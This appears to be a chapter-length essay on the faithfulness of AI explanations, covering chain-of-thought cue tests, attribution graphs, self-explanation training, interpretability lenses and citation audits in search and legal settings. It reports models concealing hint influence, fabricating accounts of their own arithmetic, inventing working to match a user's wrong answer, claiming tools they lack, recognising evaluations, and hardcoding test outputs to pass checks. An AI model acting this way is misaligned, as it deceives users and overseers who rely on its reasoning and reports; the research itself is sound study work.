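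Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning "performative". The word may be too strong for the evidence, because a model that goes through the options after settling on one could also be checking its answer and finding nothing wrong. They also report that backtracking and sudden realisations occur almost exclusively when the model's internal confidence shifts, but their figures are less clear-cut. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, such moments made up 2.0% of steps in responses that were confident throughout and 4.5% of steps in the others.

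### Three conditions for faithful reasoning

These tests detect different faults. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets out three conditions that faithful reasoning should meet. In faithful reasoning, the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, instead of going straight from the prompt to the answer.

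- **Sufficiency.** The reasoning contains enough to determine the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer remains once the reasoning is known. Reasoning that says only "a lender should weigh all the facts" fails, because it fits either decision.
- **Completeness.** Once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is the information that P still carries about A. Reasoning that omits the officer's remark fails if the remark changed the decision.
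- **Necessity.** Changing the reasoning changes the answer. The model fails if someone rewrites the paragraph about her defaults to praise her record and it still refuses her.

Reasoning can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others. A cue test checks for incomplete reasoning, while the tests by Lanham and colleagues mostly check for reasoning that wasn't necessary to reach the answer. Neither shows that reasoning is faithful in every respect.

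Reasoning can also be incomplete without leaving out anything important. If it ends with "the capital is Paris" and the answer is "B", the prompt still adds information about the answer, because only the prompt shows that Paris was option B.

Jia and colleagues tried to measure the three conditions without planting hints. To measure sufficiency, they gave the reasoning to a separate model and measured how uncertain it remained about the answer. For the other two, they blocked the model's access to either the prompt or the reasoning while it produced the answer, and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. They also calculated how sensitive the answer was to tiny changes in the prompt or the reasoning.

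A test of these measures compared two models on science questions with hints. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. The uncertainty and sensitivity measures agreed with this cue test in ranking Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the blocking measure of necessity ranked it as less faithful. This is weak evidence for the measures, because a measure has an even chance of ranking two models correctly by luck, and the standard of comparison is itself a cue test.

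### Which steps matter

Someone reading a chain of thought usually wants to know which part of it settled the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by resampling. They stopped a response just before a step, let the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from just after the step. The importance of step a, following the text s, is

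A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the chance of reaching the original answer before the step and Q(s, a) is the chance after it. The model writes every continuation itself, so nobody has to insert a mistake or a hint. A step counts as consequential if it changes the chance by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95% probability once sampling noise is taken into account.

Their main example is a response to a competition geometry problem. The model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Later, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The two steps look alike, but only the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, changed the chance of reaching the final answer, raising it from about 52% to about 94%.

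Du and colleagues found that consequential steps were rare. They collected 1,800 responses to 180 maths problems from each of three Qwen3 models, which had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, fewer than one step in 40 was consequential, and the share was even lower when the model wrote out long reasoning. Responses to easier problems were less likely to contain any consequential step.

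Long reasoning made the smallest model more accurate. Most of the gain came from responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, whose share rose from 24% to 61%, rather than from the model finding more answers along the way. In these responses, the model could have reached the answer by many routes, and the text shows only one.

Du and colleagues also combined resampling with a cue test. They gave the smallest model 100 accounts of everyday conflicts in which readers had overwhelmingly judged the writer to be in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. The cue raised the share of answers that agreed with it from 37% to 95%, and reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. In most responses, the cue had effectively fixed the answer before the reasoning began, and none of the later steps made any difference, even those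 that mentioned the cue. A response that mentions the cue could therefore pass a cue test, even though the rest of its reasoning doesn't show what decided the answer.

Du and colleagues tested whether a reader can pick out the steps that matter by asking four language models to rate the importance of each step from the text alone. Resampling gives only estimates of importance, so even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with those estimates. They therefore estimated a noise ceiling by checking how well half of the samples predicted labels drawn from the rest. The best untrained judge scored a ninth of this ceiling, and a sixth of it on a set of problems kept apart from the others.

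Training the judges on examples helped mainly when the response had reached a wrong answer. On those responses, the trained judges scored about half the ceiling, partly because the decisive step was often the one that stated the answer, which is easy to spot. On correct responses, they scored only 10–20% of the ceiling.

These results come from small models, and frontier models may behave differently. Du and colleagues analysed reasoning from models with at most 8 billion parameters. The judges were models with at most 32 billion, and none of the readers were people.

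A step can also score zero even though the argument needs it. Suppose a model is working out a logical formula and would reach the right result from any point in its reasoning. A line that works out part of the formula is necessary to the argument, but it scores zero because the model would have written something equivalent anyway. A judge who marked that line as important would be right that the argument needs it, but would overstate how much the model's answer depended on it.

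This fits the suggestion in *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) that a chain of thought is better understood as storage for the model's intermediate results than as a message to a reader.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne and colleagues make the case for taking models' explanations more seriously. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, a property that researchers call simulatability. In one of their tasks, a language model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the answer and a similar real patient who differs in one or two respects, and predicts what the first model will say about that patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

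(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the predictor makes 30% fewer errors (0.09 / 0.30), so the score is 30%.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets. Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11% to 36.5%. The chain of thought also helped when predictors read it instead of the explanation written for the user. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar before-and-after experiment with both human and AI predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

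An explanation might help predictors only because it gives sensible reasons that any competent model would share. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five model families, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the difference was small. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Across the five families, the substitutes kept between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so the predictors gained mostly from seeing a plausible case for the answer and only a little from the model's knowledge of itself.

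Among the models with reported rates, explanations misled every predictor in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, and small models generally did worst. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one, with an average score of 6.0%, and most on predicting diabetes, at 42.8%.

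The averages are therefore more useful to a developer, who wants to know how a model behaves in general, than to an applicant with a single explanation.

### Training models to give faithful reasoning

If faithful reasoning helps an observer predict a model's answers, developers can reward the model for reasoning that makes its answers easier to predict. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with models of up to 235 billion parameters. The model answers a question that contains a cue, and a second model reads its reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence. Training then makes the model more likely to write the revised reasoning and less likely to write the original.

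The method improved detection of cue influence by about 35 points on a score that combines catching real influence with avoiding false alarms. On one dataset of logic questions, the reader caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The low false-alarm rate is important because the model could otherwise have learned to report every cue as an influence.

In one case, a woman asked whether she was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and said she didn't think so. Before training, the model agreed with her and called the matter minor. After training, it still agreed, but first it gave reasons for thinking she was wrong and then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

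The model seems to have learned something fairly narrow. Detection carried over to unfamiliar cues and to other datasets, but for cues that count against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. When Hase and Potts trained on ordinary variations of a question instead of cues, predictions improved by only about two points.

On two of the four datasets in that experiment, the gain came from changes in the model's answers, which became easier to predict even without the reasoning. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the general point that a developer can either change a model's descriptions to fit its behaviour or change its behaviour to fit its descriptions.

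Jia and colleagues changed how the model learns from the reward, but not the reward itself. In their most successful method, only the chain-of-thought part of each response directly changes the model's parameters, which discourages the model from learning to answer directly from the prompt. They tried this on a code-repair task that rewarded the model for passing visible tests. Models learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs in a table, so they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about a third of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never mentioned the table. After training with the new method, it often did, although the models still cheated.

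In another experiment, a model was trained on maths problems without hints and then tested with wrong hints. It followed them about as often as an ordinarily trained model did, but was much more likely to mention them. This is better evidence of a general change than success on the cues used in training. However, the models in these experiments had only 1 to 12 billion parameters.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

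Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that people shouldn't treat a model's written reasoning as an account of its decision unless other evidence supports it. For easy questions, *Reasoning Theater* strengthens their argument. Du and colleagues' results suggest that reading the reasoning carefully won't solve the problem.

In response to the earlier cue tests, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that written reasoning can help people monitor a model even when it leaves things out, and that it tends to be faithful when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. For example, a model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing anything down, but if it needs many steps to work out what a hint implies, it is more likely to write them out, where a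 reader can see them.

The two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. METR is mainly concerned with monitoring for dangerous behaviour, which often takes planning, and the people doing the monitoring may need only a sign that something is wrong. Barez and colleagues are concerned with whether the text explains a particular decision. The findings on DeepSeek-R1 support both positions, since the model reached its answers to easy questions long before its text showed them, while on hard questions the text showed the answer as the model reached it. The usefulness of the text may also change as developers change their models. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

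A loan decision may well be easy enough for the model to settle on a refusal before it writes a word, by comparing a few figures with what it learned in training. If the reasoning mentions the officer's remark, that is some evidence that the remark mattered, though the written reasoning sometimes credits cues that made no difference. The remark may also have decided the case without appearing in the reasoning. The lender can find out by deleting the remark and running the application again several times, but someone has to suspect first that it mattered.

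## Can the model's account be checked against what happens inside it?

A developer who has the model's parameters can look for the influence of the officer's remark in the model's calculation and compare what she finds with the model's written reasons. She can see every number in the calculation, but the numbers aren't labeled, so she can't look up which ones stand for "two defaults".

Individual units of the network don't help much, because many respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units. Researchers therefore look for features, which in this field are patterns of internal activity rather than inputs such as income. Ideally, a feature is active only when one recognisable thing is present, such as a mention of Texas.

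### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps which features influenced one another and the output on a given prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build one, developed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models.

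One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might get there by way of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers investigated in five steps:

1. They train a more readable copy of part of the network. A language model contains attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and MLP layers, which process the information held at each word. The copy learns to reproduce the output of the MLP layers, but has to build it out of features.
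2. They run the prompt and list the features that are active. To label a feature, they read other texts in which it is active.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output.
4. They prune the map by removing whatever contributes little to the output, and group similar features by hand.
5. They change features in the original model and check whether its output responds as the map predicts.

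In the first step, training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × activity penalty

where the first term measures how far the copy's output is from the original's, the second grows as the copy uses more features, and λ sets the balance between them. The largest copy for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each word or word fragment. The copy is never exact, so the researchers add the difference back in as "error nodes", which make the numbers come out right but have no known meaning. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, which means they take the model's choice of which earlier words to draw on as given.

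The influence of feature s on feature t is then a simple product,

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If the Texas feature had an activity of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature had a strength of 0.5, Texas would contribute 1. The contributions reaching a feature add up to its activity, provided the total passes a threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour that the full map explained.

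The map for the Dallas prompt contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. But the map describes the copy, which could reach the same answer by a different route from the original, so the researchers had to test the map on the original model. They suppressed the model's Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then completed the sentence with "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it uses the Texas step.

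### Adding 36 and 59

The same method showed that the model gave a false account of its own arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as children learn to do at school.

The attribution graph showed parallel paths instead of any such procedure. One path estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. Another handled only the last digits, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The paths combined near the output to give 95, which fitted both results.

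Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which was still about the right size but ended in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The graph therefore predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to.

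Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add by a separate process that nobody designed. The model also gave its answer before the explanation. If it had written out the carrying steps first, the answer might have depended on those steps.

The school method is still a good justification for the answer 95, because anyone can follow it and see that the answer is right, no matter how the model reached it.

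### Reasoning backwards from a user's answer

A second case is more worrying, because the written working gave the reader no evidence at all. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required it to find cos(23423) and multiply the result by 5. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. In one version of the prompt, the user also mentioned having worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which multiplied by 5 gives 4. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.)

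In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for dividing 4 by 5, which led to the 0.8. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's claimed answer, the model's working changed to arrive at the new one. In a comparison problem with the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it got the right result whatever the user suggested.

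A user who wanted a second opinion would have received his own answer back with invented working. He could catch this with a calculator, but on a problem he couldn't check, he would probably take the agreement as confirmation.

Changing the user's answer is a kind of cue test. It needs no access to the inside of the model and is enough to show that the hint controlled the result. The graph adds the mechanism, the division by 5, which someone testing from outside would have to guess. The graph does not explain why the model used the hint at all, because that depends on attention. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find, and they note that auditors often won't have one.

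Without the hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator it did not have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, and the model seemed to be guessing. Lindsey and colleagues are more cautious about this case because their method could have missed a calculation.

### What the graphs miss

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and the prompts were not a random sample of what people ask. They say that even in the successful cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

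The work is also slow. A trained reader may spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes, but usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture, and longer to test it. Anthropic said it takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. A loan file may run to several pages, and the model may then write thousands of words of reasoning. Each word it writes would need its own graph.

Part of the problem is that the readable copy is inaccurate. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect match. They also ran a copy in place of the MLP layers of a smaller research model, without correcting its errors. On a test that left out the easiest words, the modified model chose the same next word as the original 50% of the time. When they switched off one feature and measured the effect on another, the measured effects had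 a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graph. The graphs predict effects a few layers later more accurately than effects many layers later, because the errors compound.

Some failures have a more specific cause:

- **Attention.** Asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers B. The graph traces this to the letter B in the prompt. It doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, because that happens in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.
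- **Error nodes.** When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused. Nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back any further.
- **Inactive features.** Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default and which a familiar name switches off. A model may invent an answer because these features are off, but the graph normally includes only features that are on.
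- **Labels.** Even in arithmetic, the researchers at first took a feature for adding 6 and 9 to be one for sums ending in 5. Such errors are presumably harder to notice with features for vaguer things, such as reasons to refuse a request.

Later in 2025, a follow-up on Anthropic's site for this research, the Transformer Circuits Thread, extended the graphs to include attention. It confirmed some earlier guesses that the researchers had been unable to test, but listed many open questions about attention.

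Finding something in a graph is therefore much stronger evidence than finding nothing. If a graph traces a refusal to the officer's remark, and suppressing the features involved reverses the decision, the remark almost certainly mattered. But the remark may have mattered even if it doesn't appear in the graph. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues think there is a very significant chance that their method would miss the computation an auditor needs to see in a safety audit.

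### Training a model to describe its own computations

Because reading graphs takes so long, some researchers are trying to get descriptions of internal states directly in words. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, then trained a copy of it to predict the results in words. In one experiment, they gave the model multiple-choice questions ending in a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed, and to what. In another, the model completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" while they replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a sentence about Rome.

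A prediction counted as correct only if it matched both whether the output actually changed and what the output was.

| Model predicting the behaviour of Qwen3-8B | Correct after removing the hint | Correct after changing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

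The trained copy was wrong on one in six hints and on more than a third of the internal changes, but it still did far better than the untrained model. Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers changed.

Li and colleagues take the gap between the first two rows as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. The hint result may have a simpler explanation. The explainer began as a copy of the model it explains, so it may predict what that model would answer without the hint because it would give the same answer itself. This would not require access to the other model's calculation, and it might explain why the explainer's lead over Llama is 25 points for hints but only 10 for changes to internal activity.

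In a third task, models described what individual features respond to. A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B described its own features and scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to existing labels. A version of Llama with 70 billion parameters scored between 64 and 74 on the same features, depending on how the researchers connected the two models. These scores are only a rough guide to accuracy, because the existing labels are unreliable and the language model that judged similarity matched human judgments 81% of the time. The trained copy's descriptions predicted when a feature would be active slightly better than the existing labels did.

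A trained explainer of this kind would be less useful to the refused applicant than it sounds. It predicts whether the output would change without a particular piece of the input, so somebody still has to name the officer's remark as the piece to test, and rerunning the model without the remark is more reliable. Li and colleagues themselves write that in high-stakes cases, people must always check such descriptions against more rigorous methods.

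Other researchers train one model to answer questions about another's internal activity. Li and colleagues trace this approach to Pan and colleagues (2024) and list Karvonen and colleagues (2026) among those who have since extended it to more kinds of explanation. A wrong answer from these systems can be as fluent as a right one, so a user cannot tell them apart without a separate experiment on the model being studied.

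### Words the model has not said

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that produces lists of words instead of sentences. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. At every layer, a language model holds a long list of numbers for each word it has read or written. The lens estimates which words those numbers make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

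J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the list of numbers at that layer, h(final) is the list at the last layer, and the derivative measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. They average over many positions in 1,000 texts. Without the averaging, the lens would mix up the model's general readiness to mention something with the use it happens to make of it in one text. To read an internal state, they multiply it by J(ℓ) and convert the result into word scores, just as the model does at its last layer. The highest-scoring words form the readout.

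The readout can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readout included "halfway" and "done". In some safety tests it included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers removed the patterns behind such words, some models showed harmful behaviour that they had not shown before.

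Gurnee and colleagues checked the lens partly on models with known faults. In a model trained to write malicious code, the readout included "secretly" and "trick". When they suppressed the patterns for all such words, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. According to Anthropic, these patterns also play a causal part in the reasoning tasks that rely on them, and the model can use the same pattern in several ways. For example, it can use the active pattern for "France" to give the country's capital, currency or continent.

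It is hard to give an error rate for such a readout, because a list of words isn't true or false. If "default" appeared near the top while a model was assessing a loan, the reader would know that the model was ready to mention defaults, but not whether they counted against the applicant or affected the decision at all. To find out, a researcher would have to suppress the pattern behind the word and see whether the decision changed.

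The lens also has limits. In its basic form, it can only find concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Most of what the model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the patterns the lens detects. A refusal that requires only comparing a few familiar figures might not involve them either, in which case the readout would do little to explain why the model refused.

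### Who can test this evidence

A specialist who has the model's parameters can check a graph themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for building graphs of popular open-weight models. With *circuit-tracer*, which is available on the software repository PyPI, a user can build a graph, view it in a browser, set features to any value and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, reports that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the original work.

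An outsider can't make these checks on a model whose parameters are secret. Only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, can repeat the experiments on Claude. For the work on the Jacobian lens, the company published a commentary by outside experts it had invited, including two neuroscientists whose theory of the brain inspired the research. Such commentary is useful, but it doesn't replicate the experiments. A lender that rents a commercial model is also an outsider, as is an expert hired by the refused applicant.

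Domain experts can judge part of a graph. Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the pregnancy and the blood pressure led to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these led to the suggestion. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku suggested loss of appetite instead, which would fit a problem with the bile ducts or gallbladder. An obstetrician can judge whether this is sound medicine, but she has to trust the researchers that the features stand for preeclampsia and that nothing important was pruned from the graph. In another case, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared two diagnoses or had simply picked a common question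 about heart trouble.

A lay reader can't check the medicine or the labels. The applicant could open a graph of her refusal in a browser, but even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The simple diagrams in the papers are summaries that specialists made by hand. She would have to rely on a summary written by a specialist or by another model. A specialist can at least show her the result of an experiment, such as the decision with and without the features for the officer's remark. If she has only another model's summary, she can't test whether that explanation is faithful either.

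## Can an answer be traced to its sources, and do readers check them?

A cited source is easier to check than an attribution graph, because anyone who can find the document can compare it with the answer. Many chatbots and search engines now put a link or a citation number after each sentence. Suppose a loan officer asks a chatbot whether the lender's policy requires her to refuse an applicant with two defaults, and it answers yes and cites section 4 of the policy manual. She can ask whether section 4 exists, whether it supports the answer, and whether the chatbot used it to produce the answer.

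Some citations refer to sources that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers relied on six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. In a 2025 claim against Qatar National Bank in the High Court in London, the claimant's side cited 45 cases, of which 18 did not exist and many others did not support the point they were cited for. Tumbridge and Peake (2026), two technology lawyers, write that invented authorities have drawn criticism from many courts and tribunals and led to new guidance.

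A lawyer can check that a cited case exists in a minute, but she has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. Reading it won't show whether the model used the case to produce its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives an example in which a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. The model has two documents, one that states this and one that praises Berlin's nightlife. If it cites the nightlife document, the citation doesn't support the answer. A reader can confirm the answer if the model cites the other document, but the model may have produced the answer from its training and then attached a document that agreed with it, which researchers call post-rationalization.

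A reader who only wants to know the capital of Germany doesn't need to know whether a chatbot used its source or answered from its training, just as someone can check a path through a maze without knowing how the program found it. The loan officer sometimes does need to know, because if the lender changes section 4 of the manual, a chatbot that uses the manual should change its answer, but one that answers from its training may not.

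### Where citations come from

Most systems that cite documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits a collection of documents into passages, searches for the few that best match the question, and places them in the prompt with numbers. The model then writes an answer and cites the passages by number. A log of the search shows which passages the model had available, but not which ones it used. The citation numbers don't establish this either, because the model generates them along with the rest of the text.

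Other systems write the answer first and then search for a document that fits each sentence. These documents can be good evidence for the answer, but they can't show how the model produced it, because the model hadn't seen them when it wrote the answer.

One way to test whether a passage had an effect is to remove it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) do this in *ContextCite*. Their program removes random sets of passages from the prompt many times and calculates how likely the model is to give its original answer each time. It then fits a simple formula,

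log-odds of the original answer ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if passage i is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't. The weight wᵢ estimates how much the passage contributed. This is much the same idea as LIME, with passages in place of facts about a borrower. A large weight is evidence that the model used the passage, but the model may have misread it, so someone still has to check whether it supports the answer. The weights can also mislead when two passages state the same fact, because either can make up for the other's absence.

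These methods don't help when the answer came from the model's training. *OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's own open models for long word-for-word matches with an answer. A match shows that the wording was in the training data, but not that the matching document caused the answer, because the model could have learned the same fact from thousands of other pages. Outsiders also can't run the search on a model whose training data are secret.

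Influence functions try to estimate the causal effect that a text match leaves open. They ask how the probability of an answer would change if one training example had counted slightly more:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here ∇L is the slope of the model's error on the training example, and H describes how the total error curves as the parameters change. Researchers use both to estimate how the extra weight would have shifted the parameters. ∇f measures how the answer's log-probability changes as the parameters shift. For large models, researchers can only approximate this calculation, and checking the estimates by retraining the model many times would take a great deal of computation. An influential example doesn't necessarily support the answer, because the model may have learned a style or a false belief from it.

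### Moving a citation with four words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether adding a few matching words to a passage could make a model cite it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, a question and five passages, and told it to end every sentence with one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence of its answer, added them to a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again.

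Khan and Bhuyan asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

To count only the citations that the added words had caused, they calculated

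P(model cites passage | words added) − P(model cites passage | words not added)

The rate was 14.0% and 14.8% on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The subtraction made no difference here because the test used only passages that the model did not cite without the extra words. Another version of the test added the words to a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage every time without the words and in 79% to 90% of cases with them, so the high rate is not evidence that the words led the model to cite it.

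Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. These agents did no better, and one did slightly worse. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement. But it suggests that training a model to answer correctly won't by itself make its citations much more faithful.

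Khan and Bhuyan showed that a few matching words can sometimes lead a model to cite a passage instead of a better source, though larger models may be harder to mislead in this way. Their rates don't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Before they changed the passages, the model had cited a suitable article about Ledger. After the change, the cartoon passage contained part of the answer, so the model may have used it. A citation that stays in place can still be unfaithful, because the model may have been able to name the actor without the cited source.

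### How often the source supports the sentence

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, the usual baseline, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The first figure is lower partly because it counts sentences with no citation as unsupported.

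Later audits also cover "deep research" agents, which search many web pages and write a long report. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested public systems including GPT-5, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, and used a language model to judge whether the sources supported each statement. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. Many statements had no support in any source the system listed.

*German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports a study of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. The linked source did not support 56% of the correct answers, so readers who followed those links would not have found the answers confirmed.

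Comparing these figures with the 2023 baseline isn't a reliable way to tell whether citations have improved, because the audits used different questions and judges, and one counted sentences or citations while another counted whole answers. Automated judges can also accept weak evidence. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research assistants, instructs its judge to accept a reference that has only a title if the title suggests the paper is likely to be relevant. Under this rule, a paper called "Tetracycline and children's teeth" could count as support for the claim that tetracycline is good for children's teeth, whatever the paper found.

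*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tests separately whether each link opens, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether the facts in the report agree with the page. As agents searched more deeply, their factual accuracy fell, while their scores on the first two tests stayed about the same. A long list of working links to relevant pages is therefore poor evidence that a report is accurate. The paper suggests that accuracy fell because the agents had too much information to combine.

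A long report also takes more work to check. If it only lists the 200 pages that the agent opened, the reader doesn't know which one to read to check a particular claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that agents should link each important claim to its specific evidence and show where sources contradict one another.

### Google's summaries in court

In LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court considered who is responsible when the sources don't support an AI answer. The judgment, issued on 28 May and reported by the press in June, concerned two AI Overviews about a pair of related publishers. The overviews had appeared after someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. They began with "yes" and described subscription traps, frequent changes of name, and unexpected bills for services such as company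 listings after phone calls that had never taken place. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious company named in the overviews. The first source was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users could check the summary by following its links. It also pointed to complaints about the publishers on review sites. The court ordered Google to stop spreading most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It held that the summaries were Google's own statements, because they organised and evaluated the material in new words and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. It accepted that users might be able to check the links, but held that this didn't excuse Google for making false statements. The judges added that the summaries would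 be much less useful if people had to read every source anyway.

The court also thought Google could have compared the summaries with the pages behind them, which is essentially what the audits do. It was willing to consider a duty to check that begins only when someone complains, as the publishers had in this case. The judgment is therefore less definite than Tumbridge and Peake's reading, which is that a court may require Google to check every summary before showing it.

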